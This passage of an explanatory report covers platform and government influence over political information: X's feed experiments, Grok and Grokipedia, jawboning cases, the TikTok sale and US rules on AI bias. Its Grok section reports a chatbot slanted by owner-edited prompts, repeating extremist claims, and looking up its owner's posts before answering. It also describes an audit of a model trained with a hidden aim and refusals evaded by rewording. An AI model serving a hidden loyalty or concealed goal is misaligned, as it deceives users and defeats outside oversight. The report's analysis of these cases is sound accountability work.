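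With the fact-checkers gone, it is harder to find out whether exposure has risen, because researchers used the list to measure it. The research published since the change is therefore mostly indirect. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, from May 2026, found that notes slow the spread of the posts they correct. In an experiment with claims about homelessness, *Trust the crowd*, also from 2026, found that corrections from ordinary users reduced people's confidence in false statements as much as corrections from experts did. But a note typically appears after a post has spread widely. Meta's own Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation, judged in March 2026 that the notes were not an adequate substitute for the fact-checkers.

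Any increase in falsehoods may still have little effect on what the average user believes. In 2020, only 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw came from untrustworthy sources, and removing most of it had no effect that researchers could measure. The true amount of misleading material was larger, because fact-checkers missed so much. UTS cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers flagged. That estimate weakens the reassuring result from 2020, but it also suggests that the old system protected people less than its defenders assumed.

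### Did moderation suppress one side?

Conservatives can point to a strong pattern of platform decisions that went against their side. The platforms restricted a largely authentic story that hurt the Democratic candidate, and less than three months later they removed a Republican president from their services. Twitter admitted within days that it had handled the story wrongly, but Zuckerberg did not admit the same of Facebook until 2024. Meta's fact-checking also mainly affected the right. A study of 208 million Facebook users, which Iyer summarises, found that most sources of misinformation had predominantly conservative audiences.

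That imbalance does not prove bias, because a neutral rule would also affect conservatives more if they shared more false stories. But the study relied on the fact-checkers' verdicts to decide what was false, so it cannot prove that they were neutral either. The laptop story is better evidence for the conservative complaint, since Twitter applied its rule about hacked material without knowing whether the material had been hacked. The January bans are more defensible, because Trump had spent two months telling his followers that the election was stolen, some of them had just attacked Congress, and he had 12 days left in office.

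The Meta experiments weaken the larger claims on both sides. If removing misinformation for three months has no visible effect on beliefs, then moderation probably did not protect many voters from deception or lose Trump many votes. But surveys of average opinion can miss other harms. For about 2.5% of Facebook users, most of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups came from untrustworthy sources. With 231 million adult accounts in the country, that is almost 6 million accounts, and a few thousand people are enough for a riot. The newspaper's loss of its account was also a loss of free speech, whether or not it changed any votes.

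The companies' restrictions did not entrench anyone. Trump could still run for office, rival channels carried the material the platforms had restricted, and the companies reversed their main decisions within about two years. But voters and courts had little direct part in those reversals. Zuckerberg made the decisions at Meta, and Musk could make them at Twitter because he had bought the company for $44 billion.

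## X and Grok under one owner

Elon Musk gained control of a feed when he bought Twitter, which he renamed X, and he has since added a chatbot, Grok, and an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which Grok writes. Someone who sees a claim on X can ask Grok whether it is true and then look it up in Grokipedia without leaving Musk's products. Musk also takes sides in politics more openly than the owners of rival platforms. He endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024 and spent more than $250 million on that year's election. He was also the biggest known Republican donor of the 2026 midterms, according to The New Republic's *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*.

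### From Twitter to SpaceX

Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022 and dismissed about half of its 7,500 employees the following week. He told the BBC that about 1,500 were left by April 2023.

Twitter had given free blue check marks to politicians, journalists and other prominent people after confirming their identities. Musk began to sell the marks for $8 a month. Pranksters bought them for fake accounts, including one that posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. X also began to rank paying users' replies higher, which gave them a larger audience.

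In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Musk had been angry when a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl drew more views than his own, and that engineers then changed the ranking code to multiply the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. Musk denied that his posts had received more than their normal reach. The next month the company published part of its code, which included labels recording whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Musk. The company said it had used the labels only for statistics, and it deleted them.

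Musk has since moved X into larger companies that he also controls. His AI company, xAI, bought X in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, but some of Musk's shares carry ten votes each and let him choose most of the board.

### An experiment with the feed

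Users of X can choose between two feeds. "Following" shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. "For you", the default, uses an algorithm to reorder those posts, hide some and add others from accounts they don't follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared the two feeds in an experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They didn't need the company's permission because any user could switch feeds. In the summer of 2023 they paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. At the end, 4,965 people answered questions about politics.

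About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, and the experiment switched the algorithm on for half of them. The other three quarters had been using the algorithm, and the experiment switched it off for half of those.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Algorithm switched on | Effect of switching on (points) | Effect of switching off (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
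| Shared Republican priorities, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations across all the questions on policy and current events. The shift came almost entirely from Republicans and independents. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions. Neither change affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

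The whole positive result comes from only 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed. The true effect on views of Zelensky could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 13 points. The estimate for switching the algorithm off is more precise because it comes from more than 3,700 people.

The study did not measure votes, but a rough calculation suggests how much the algorithm could shift national opinion. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 21% of American adults said they used X. If the algorithm moved all of them by 5.5 points on the Trump investigations, national opinion would move by about 1.2 points (0.21 × 5.5). That is probably too high, because occasional users see less of the feed than the participants did. But the estimate also leaves out people who hear about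 posts on X from journalists or politicians.

### Why switching the algorithm off did nothing

The researchers also collected the posts that some participants saw, or would have seen, on each feed. One way to compare the feeds is an amplification ratio, which *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) defines as the likelihood of seeing a kind of post on the algorithmic feed relative to the chronological one:

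amplification ratio = share of the algorithmic feed ÷ share of the chronological feed

Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, a ratio of 1.17. The ratio for liberal posts was 1.03, though both feeds had about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. The largest difference was in posts from news organisations, which made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological one, a ratio of 0.42. Posts from political activists took up much of that space in the algorithmic feed.

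People who saw more of the conservative activists began to follow some of them. If they later went back to the chronological feed, they still saw those activists' posts, because that feed shows everyone a user follows. Gauthier and colleagues estimated that seven weeks on the algorithmic feed had increased conservative accounts' share of people's chronological feeds by 9 percentage points, although few participants supplied the data for this estimate.

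The same process could explain why switching off the algorithm in the 2020 Meta experiments had no effect on political attitudes. If Facebook's algorithm had already changed whom people followed, three months without it would not have undone that.

Two other explanations are plausible. First, the people on X's chronological feed had deliberately chosen it. They were slightly older and better educated than other users, and more of them used X for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but people who like to control their own feed may also differ in ways that no survey recorded. Second, X's algorithm had far more political material to rearrange. Politics made up about half of the posts in the X experiment but only a small part of what most Facebook users saw in 2020. An experiment that switched Facebook's algorithm on for people who had never used it would help decide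 between these explanations, but hardly any such people exist.

### How far the tilt is Musk's doing

Twitter's algorithm favoured the right before Musk bought the company. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, used data from 2020 to compare millions of users with a group Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016. In six of the seven countries they studied, the algorithm amplified politicians on the mainstream right more than those on the mainstream left. In Britain, it increased the reach of Conservative politicians' posts by 176% and Labour politicians' by 112%.

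Nobody at Twitter is known to have intended this. The ranking formula favours posts that people react to, and in Gauthier and colleagues' data, posts on the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes as those on the chronological feed. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist who commented on the experiment for Science Media Centre Spain, attributes the shift in opinion to this engagement, which happened to favour conservative posts in the United States at the time. The experiment took place about a year before Musk endorsed Trump. It therefore measures how much X's feed can influence opinion but is weak evidence that Musk was using it to do so.

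Research from the 2024 campaign addresses that question more directly but doesn't settle it. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara created 120 artificial accounts with different political leanings and collected more than 9 million posts from their feeds in October and November. According to the summary in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), right-leaning accounts benefited most when the algorithm recommended posts from strangers. This resembles the 2020 pattern, so it could have the same cause.

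Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, two Australian academics, found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238% from about 13 July 2024, the day he endorsed Trump. These increases were much larger than those for the other prominent accounts they compared. A change to the algorithm could explain the jump, but people may also have been more interested in reading Musk, because a gunman had shot at Trump that day and Musk had just become a central figure in the campaign. Only the company's records could show how much each factor contributed, and X had ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023.

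If Musk did decide to use the feed politically, users might not notice. During the same campaign, Piccardi and colleagues used software to move hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds. About 74% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed no effect on their experience. Yet a week of the altered feeds had changed participants' feelings towards the other party by an amount the researchers compare to roughly three years of the long-term change in American attitudes. The researchers found no clear effect on how much people used X, so an owner could probably move such posts up or down without losing much advertising. The study did not follow participants long enough to show whether the change in feelings lasted.

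### Grok in 2025

xAI launched Grok in late 2023 as a less inhibited rival to ChatGPT. It answers questions in its own app, and on X anyone can summon it into a public conversation by tagging it. In 2025 it caused four scandals that each exposed a different kind of influence.

In February, users found that Grok's system prompt, the text it receives before every conversation, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

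On 14 May Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, where Musk was born, in reply to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Musk had often posted about the claim. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation early that morning. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It never said publicly who made the change.

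In June Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing political violence had been deadlier than left-wing violence. In early July xAI added a line to Grok's prompt telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the line and apologised. It blamed instructions, active for 16 hours, that had made Grok imitate the tone of users it replied to, including extremists.

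The fourth case came with the release of Grok 4 a day later. When users asked for its opinion on subjects such as the war between Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. Nobody has found an instruction to do this. xAI said that Grok, when asked what it thought, reasoned that it had no opinions and looked up what the company or Musk might have said. xAI then added an instruction to the prompt for Grok to reach its own conclusions. If xAI's account is right, an assistant can come to favour its owner without anyone instructing it to.

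Users noticed all four problems quickly and xAI reversed each within days, mainly because the changes were clumsy. A prompt that made Grok slightly more sympathetic to Musk's views on South Africa, and only when users asked about the country, might have lasted for months.

### How Grok answers political questions now

Musk wants Grok to be politically different from its rivals. In February 2026 he wrote that "Grok must win" or a "woke" AI would rule over people, according to Newsmax's *Musk* (2026). An xAI spokesperson told Fox News that the new version was the only "non-woke" AI in existence (*Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). Musk's favourite example was whether America is on stolen land. Grok's answer was no, while its rivals' answers were either yes or that the matter was complicated.

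Tests with more questions give less consistent results. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, a Washington Post investigation from June 2026 found that 40% of Grok 4.3's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. That was half the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but Grok still leaned left more often than right. The Decoder suggests this is because Grok learned from much the same text as other chatbots, or from their answers. On transgender rights, however, Grok argued only the conservative side, which Musk shares. The Decoder takes this as a sign that somebody intervened on that subject, which is a reasonable suspicion but has not been proven.

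A study that autumn seemed to find the opposite. Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The researchers used the version of each model that software developers buy. The consumer apps refused to answer the same question, although Parikh said simple rewording got around the refusals.

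Parikh then repeated 30 of the races with web search switched off. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them. Grok declined to choose in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats*. So GPT's preference seems to come from its training, while Grok's comes largely from what it searches for and finds. Grok looked up candidates' positions on immigration, taxes and crime more often than GPT did, and GPT looked up their positions on healthcare and abortion more often. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers, and posts on X appeared in 41%.

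X's algorithm gives Musk an indirect way to influence Grok. Posts the algorithm makes popular are more likely to turn up when Grok searches X, so a change to the algorithm could also change Grok's answers.

### Grokipedia

Musk launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 to compete with Wikipedia, which he considers captured by left-wing activists. It began with about 885,000 articles, many of which Grok had copied or adapted from Wikipedia, and now has more than 6 million. Readers can suggest corrections, but Grok decides whether to accept them.

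Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, counted 32 errors in a Grokipedia article about Adair's own journalism career. A second article merged Adair with a baseball player of the same name. Adair also found that Grokipedia was good at finding obscure details and could add balance that some Wikipedia articles lack.

Critics object more to Grokipedia's choice of sources. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* quotes an analysis in which nearly 22% of Grokipedia articles relied on blacklisted sources, compared with 2% on Wikipedia. Franziska Heine, who runs Wikimedia's German branch, told Espinosa Wang (2026), in *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA*, that Grokipedia was full of prejudice, and gave its coverage of the supposed genocide of white South Africans as an example. Grok repeatedly mentioned the same subject in May 2025, and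 Musk posts about it, so a user who checked one of his services against another could find the same slant on X, Grok and Grokipedia.

Grokipedia has so far been too neglected to be a very effective means of shaping public discourse. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined more than 34,000 pages and found no decision on any suggested correction after late April 2026. The article on SpaceX did not mention that the company had gone public. The public edit log had also become unreliable, because it listed corrections as rejected after Grok had accepted and apparently used them. Edits resumed in late September, and a redesign followed, according to ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026).

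Grokipedia's audience is also modest, with an outside estimate of 6.7 million visits in June 2026. The site's own counter shows 83 million views for its article on Barack Obama alone, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate unless software generated most of them. Other companies' chatbots may bring its contents to more people. An analysis from March found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in the answers of ChatGPT, Google's AI search and similar services, compared with about 25 million of Wikipedia.

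### Where an owner can steer a model

An owner can influence a chatbot at four main stages, and outsiders would need a different test for each.

| Stage | What the owner can change | Example from Grok | How outsiders could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text from which the model learns | Musk's plan in June 2025 to have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and retrain on the result | Inspect the data, or compare many answers with search switched off |
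| Post-training | Which answers the company rewards | Possibly the answers on transgender rights | Put the same questions to successive versions and to rival models |
| System prompt | The standing instructions | The South Africa replies | Read the prompt, or watch for answers that change overnight |
| Retrieval | What the model searches for and which sources it finds | Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts | Read the searches and citations, then switch search off and compare |

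Changes to the prompt are the quickest to make and usually the easiest to spot. Changes to the training data are slow and expensive, but they leave no single sentence for a journalist to find. They are also hard to tell apart from an honest attempt to remove errors, which is how Musk described his plan.

### Checks on the owner

xAI's promise to publish its prompts has been of some use. Reporters could connect the antisemitic posts of July 2025 with the new line about political incorrectness because the line was public. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under successive published prompts and found that by July its answers to more than half had moved to the right. But outsiders have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. In the Convovo test, every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens, perhaps 900 words, that the researchers could neither read nor remove.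 A published prompt also would not have revealed that Grok 4 was going to consult Musk's posts.

Outside audits of the feed have similar gaps. In October 2025 Musk said that Grok would read every post on X to help choose what people see. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined X's released code and found that Grok can attach 13 labels to each post, one of which classes its politics as left, right or neutral. That code counts the political labels but does not use them to rank posts. The release leaves out the settings X runs, so the audit could not establish whether the company uses the counts for advertising or to train other models. European law gives regulators some power to demand such settings, and a regulator that obtained them could find out.

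A hidden loyalty, where a model behaves normally until its owner's interests are at stake, is the hardest thing to test for. A simple test is to have Grok judge the same rocket contract twice, once with SpaceX as the supplier and once with an invented company name. If it judges the SpaceX version more favorably, it is biased. An owner could defeat this test by training the model to show the loyalty only in rare circumstances that testers would not think to try.

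A 2025 experiment provides some evidence on how much access testers need. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover what it was. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, failed. Nearly everyone who has tested Grok from outside has had only the fourth team's level of access. The exercise was also easier than a real investigation, because the teams knew there was something to find.

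### Users, money and rivals

SpaceX counted about 550 million monthly users of X and Grok combined in March 2026. About 117 million of them used Grok's features, far fewer than use ChatGPT. The combined total had risen by 30 million in three months, but Social Media Today points out that X alone had previously claimed 600 million. Users now write about 350 million posts a day, compared with the 500 million that X reported in 2023, though the two counts may not cover the same things.

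People who dislike Musk's politics can use other platforms. Bluesky remains small beside X, but Threads, which Meta launched in 2023, had more than 400 million monthly users by August 2025. Departures to these platforms weaken X's claim to be where everyone talks about politics. They may do less to reduce its influence on opinion, because many of the users who quit X were on the left, and in the feed experiment the algorithm hardly changed Democrats' views.

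Advertisers left as well. Quarterly revenue fell from $1.18 billion in Twitter's last report before the sale to about $752 million in the third quarter of 2025, when X lost $577 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk's X Shows Revenue Growth And Early Stabilisation*. Losses on that scale would force most owners to change course or sell, but Musk, like the owners Dragomir describes, can afford to lose money on a media company. SpaceX made a net profit of $4.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. Most of SpaceX's AI revenue comes from renting computers to other developers, including Anthropic and Google, so these competitors now help to fund Grok.

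Musk's support has not made Republicans secure. He fell out with Trump in June 2025 and talked about founding his own party, but later returned to the Republicans as a donor. They did badly in the November 2026 midterms despite his money and whatever help they got from X and Grok. Voters can remove the politicians Musk supports, but he will keep control of X, Grok and Grokipedia for as long as he holds a majority of the votes in SpaceX.

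## Government pressure on platforms and AI companies in the United States and the European Union

Musk can change X's feed because he controls the company. Elected officials in Washington and Brussels own no large platform, but they can fine one, investigate it, hold up its merger or force its sale. They can also try to change what a company carries without a legal order, sometimes just by asking. American lawyers call this informal pressure jawboning. Suppose the transport minister's spokesman telephones a platform about the bridge story and mentions that the cabinet is reviewing the company's taxes. The platform may remove the link to avoid trouble with the government.

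The First Amendment bars the US government from restricting most speech but does not stop private companies from removing it from their platforms. An official who cannot lawfully ban a post therefore has an incentive to ask the platform to remove it voluntarily.

### The White House and COVID posts

In 2021 officials in President Biden's White House pressed Facebook, and to a lesser extent Twitter and YouTube, to suppress posts that discouraged vaccination. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) quotes some of their messages, including one from an official annoyed that Facebook had left up a post: "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". White House spokespeople publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, which protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

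The officials said they were trying to save lives in a pandemic. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued, arguing that the government had used the platforms to censor them. Lower courts largely agreed and ordered several agencies to stop. In June 2024 the Supreme Court overturned that order, six to three. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown that officials were likely to cause them future injury that a court order could prevent. They needed evidence that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform restricted a particular plaintiff's posts on that topic.

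The evidence that government pressure caused the platforms' decisions was mixed. Facebook had announced stricter COVID rules in early February 2021, before the White House began contacting it, and platforms sometimes told officials that a post they had flagged broke no rules. The plaintiff with the best case, health activist Jill Hines, could perhaps link some of her restrictions to the White House. But the pressure had largely subsided by the time she sued in 2022, so she could not show that it was likely to lead to further restrictions on her.

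The Court did not decide whether the pressure had been lawful. Justice Samuel Alito, in a dissent quoted in ABA Journal's *5th Circuit 'glossed over complexities,' Supreme Court says*, warned that the pressure would become "an attractive model for future officials". Free Press, a media policy campaign group, answered the charge of censorship by saying that officials sometimes need to give platforms facts, for instance about foreign interference or incitement to violence. That is a good defence of sharing information, but not of hints about antitrust law.

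A few weeks earlier, in a case about New York's insurance regulator and the National Rifle Association, the Court had unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech. Users can rarely enforce that rule, because they seldom learn why a post disappeared. *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?* (Sperry, 2024) concludes that in practice only the platforms can sue. Platforms have much to lose by suing. Mark Zuckerberg did not publicly complain about the White House's pressure on Meta until August 2024, three years after most of it had occurred.

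The lawsuit ended in a settlement between parties who mostly agreed. By March 2026, Trump's appointees ran the agencies that the plaintiffs had sued, and Jay Bhattacharya, a former plaintiff, directed one of them, the National Institutes of Health. The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the Surgeon General and the federal disease-control and cybersecurity agencies from threatening five named platforms with punishment to make them suppress lawful posts. The judge has approved the decree, which lasts ten years, according to Particle's *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media*.

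The parties to the Missouri v. Biden settlement agreed that it was not an admission of any disputed fact beyond what its text explicitly states, but the Office of Senator Eric Schmitt's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) presents it as proof that the government censored Americans. The settlement protects only the plaintiffs' own posts, and if officials violate it, the court can only make them withdraw their statements. The settlement also does not cover the White House, which sent the most aggressive messages.

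### Florida and Texas against the platforms

In 2021, after platforms suspended Trump's accounts, Florida and Texas passed laws to make platforms remove less. Republican leaders in both states said the laws would protect users from censorship. Florida prohibited large platforms from banning political candidates or demoting their posts. Texas prohibited platforms with more than 50 million monthly American users from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, objected that a state also controls speech when it dictates what a feed must carry. The states replied that platforms only transmit other people's speech, much as a telephone company does.

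The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) explains that the Supreme Court sent the cases over the two laws back to the lower courts in July 2024 because those courts had considered only news feeds, and the laws might also cover services such as private messaging and payments. But a majority wrote that Facebook and YouTube make protected "expressive choices" when they select and order posts in their main feeds, and that a state may not override those choices to impose its own idea of ideological balance. Justice Alito called this part of the opinion nonbinding.

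The injunctions against the Florida and Texas laws stayed in place, according to NetChoice. On 19 June 2026 a federal judge in Florida refused to decide the Florida case without a trial, so it was still unresolved five years after it began. The Texas case also went back to a trial court.

The principle in Moody that protects a newspaper from a governor's retaliation also protects Musk. If X's algorithm favours conservative activists, an American state cannot order X to show more posts by liberals. Users who dislike the slant have to rely on competition or publicity.

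### The forced sale of TikTok

In April 2024 Congress passed a law with support from both parties that gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. If ByteDance did not sell, app stores and hosting companies would have to drop the app. The government argued that China could use TikTok to collect data on some 170 million Americans and could secretly order ByteDance to change what they saw. TikTok and its users objected that the law would close one of the country's largest forums because of what might appear there. The government answered that it was regulating who owned TikTok, and that a new owner could show the same videos.

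The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok divestiture law on 17 January 2025, citing the danger to personal data. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed the Court's decision not to endorse the government's other justification, preventing "covert content manipulation", because some people may see the same conduct as editorial judgement.

Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020 but had since changed his mind. On his first day back in office, he told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. He extended that promise repeatedly for a year, although Congress had allowed only one extension of 90 days, and no court stopped him. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American app stores when the ban began and restored it only in mid-February, after the Justice Department assured them that it would not prosecute. Throughout 2025, Trump could therefore enforce the ban whenever he chose, which gave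 him more power over TikTok than Congress had intended.

The sale closed on 22 January 2026, a day before the last deadline. SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026) reports that the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, has a seven-member board. The shares below come from a company memo that TechInformed summarises, and the 5% is what remains of the new investors' half.

| Owner | Share of TikTok's US venture |
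|---|---|
| Oracle | 15% |
| Silver Lake, a Californian investment firm | 15% |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm | 15% |
| Other new investors | 5% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is a Trump ally. An Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund backs MGX (Caixin Global, 2026). The law has removed one foreign government's possible influence but left another with a minority stake.

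Control of the algorithm is less clear than ownership. The joint venture announced that it will retrain and update the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, keep the algorithm in Oracle's cloud and make its own decisions on content moderation. But ByteDance wrote the original software and licenses it to the venture. The 2024 law forbade the two to cooperate in running the algorithm, and Trump settled the question of compliance by declaring that the deal met the law's requirements. Fortune (2026) points out that the arrangement closely resembles "Project Texas", a 2023 plan under which ByteDance would have stored data in the United States and let officials inspect its code; the main difference is who owns the company.

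### What TikTok showed before and after the sale

People have accused TikTok of several different slants. In 2023 the Rutgers-based Network Contagion Research Institute compared sixty hashtags on TikTok and Instagram and concluded that TikTok was probably suppressing topics that embarrassed China. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, fault the comparison for ignoring the platforms' different ages, audiences and regional availability. During the 2024 campaign, Ibrahim and other colleagues ran automated accounts on TikTok. Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 12% more content from their own side than accounts that started with Democratic videos. In 2025, while Trump was keeping the app running in the United States, the Rutgers group reported that TikTok was suppressing criticism of him. TikTok told Fox News that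 the researchers had searched for terms it restricted for other reasons, such as profanity or links to election misinformation.

New complaints began within days of the sale. Users told PBS that they could not post or see videos about Jeffrey Epstein, the sex offender and former friend of Trump's, or about Renee Good and Alex Pretti, whom federal agents had shot dead in Minneapolis. *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), a study by eight academics for Good Authority, tracked more than 100,000 videos, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026). On 25 January posts containing "ice" (the immigration agency), "trump" and "epstein" fell almost to zero, but so did posts containing "recipe" and "oscar". The political posts recovered about a day later. This matches TikTok's explanation that a data centre had failed, during a winter storm that cut power across much of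 the eastern and southern United States.

The academics could not rule out subtler suppression, such as demoting videos against Trump and promoting an equal number in his favour. They also warn that false accusations can weaken the deterrent to real censorship, because a company that everyone already believes is helping the president loses little by actually doing so.

Ibrahim and Girmay looked for slower changes. In April 2026 they recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos about Trump, immigration enforcement, and Israel and the Palestinians, posted by 67 accounts. When they treated all 556,946 readings as independent, one side seemed to get fewer views per follower, and the probability of such a gap arising by chance was below one in 10¹⁴⁰. But a video's view count changes little from one hour to the next, so each later reading adds very little evidence. When they counted each account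 once, the gap largely disappeared, and what remained came from differences in account size and language. The supposedly suppressed accounts were larger, and on Israel and the Palestinians they posted mostly in Arabic.

This is good evidence against heavy suppression on two of the three topics, but there were too few videos on the third, immigration enforcement, to tell. With only 67 accounts, the study could miss a modest slant, and it has no figures from before the sale. Public view counts also include people outside the United States, whose feeds the joint venture does not run, so they would understate a change that affected only Americans. Nobody has yet shown that the new owners have slanted TikTok, but outsiders lack the data to rule it out.

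### Broadcast licences and mergers

American television stations need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must also approve the transfer of licences when a company buys stations. The law forbids the FCC to censor programmes but requires it to act in the public interest. Brendan Carr, whom Trump made chairman in January 2025, argues that broadcasters use public airwaves for free and owe the public fair coverage in return. Critics say that Carr mainly objects to coverage Trump dislikes.

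Paramount, which owned the CBS network, needed the FCC's approval in 2025 for an $8 billion merger with the film company Skydance. Trump was suing CBS over its editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in 2024, and many lawyers thought he had a weak case. Paramount paid $16 million to settle in early July. The FCC approved the merger three weeks later, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias. Paramount denied any connection between the settlement and the approval. Skydance's head, David Ellison, is Larry Ellison's son, so one family now controls CBS and has an interest in TikTok.

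Carr had less success with ABC. In September 2025 he suggested on a podcast that its stations could face consequences over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, saying "We can do this the easy way or the hard way". Nexstar, a station owner that needed the FCC's approval for a merger, said it would drop the programme, and ABC suspended it the same day. Viewers cancelled subscriptions to services owned by Disney, ABC's parent, and even some Republican senators criticised Carr. Kimmel returned within a week and drew an audience of more than 6 million on television and several times that online.

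The threats continued in January 2026, when the FCC warned talk shows that they might have to give rival candidates equal time. A month later Stephen Colbert of CBS said the network's lawyers had kept an interview with a Democratic Senate candidate off the air, though CBS said it had only given legal advice. Colbert's programme posted the interview on YouTube, which needs no licence, and millions watched it. In July Carr threatened ABC again, this time for not airing Trump's claims of election fraud, according to headlines in Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026), which called the threats empty.

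A licence case against a national network would take years and could fail in court, so the FCC may never win one. Companies give in because they cannot delay a merger that long. Disney had no merger at stake, so it was freer to put Kimmel back on the air.

### Washington's rules for political bias in AI

Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" in July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December, the White House budget office issued procurement rules that agencies had to adopt by March 2026. Sellers must document how a model works and give users a way to report bad answers. If a model fails to comply, an agency can cancel the contract and charge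 the seller for removing the model.

The order's stated purpose is to give officials reliable answers. Opponents object that it takes a side, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts the truth and mentions no conservative equivalent. Defenders reply that any customer may decide what to buy, and that the order does not govern what companies sell to the public. This is a strong legal argument, but training a separate model for one customer is expensive, so in practice the order may also affect the models sold to the public. The government is not yet a very valuable customer, however, since OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to federal agencies for a dollar in 2025.

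On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, published a draft statement under which a company may be deceiving customers if it secretly steers a chatbot towards ideological aims. The National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* explains that steering could also include avoiding controversial topics or trying to limit legal risk. A company that does this would have to tell users, prominently and perhaps repeatedly, that the system isn't designed to give the best possible answer. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. The consumer versions of Grok and ChatGPT declined to recommend candidates in the 2026 midterms, and the draft might require companies to disclose that sort of caution to users.

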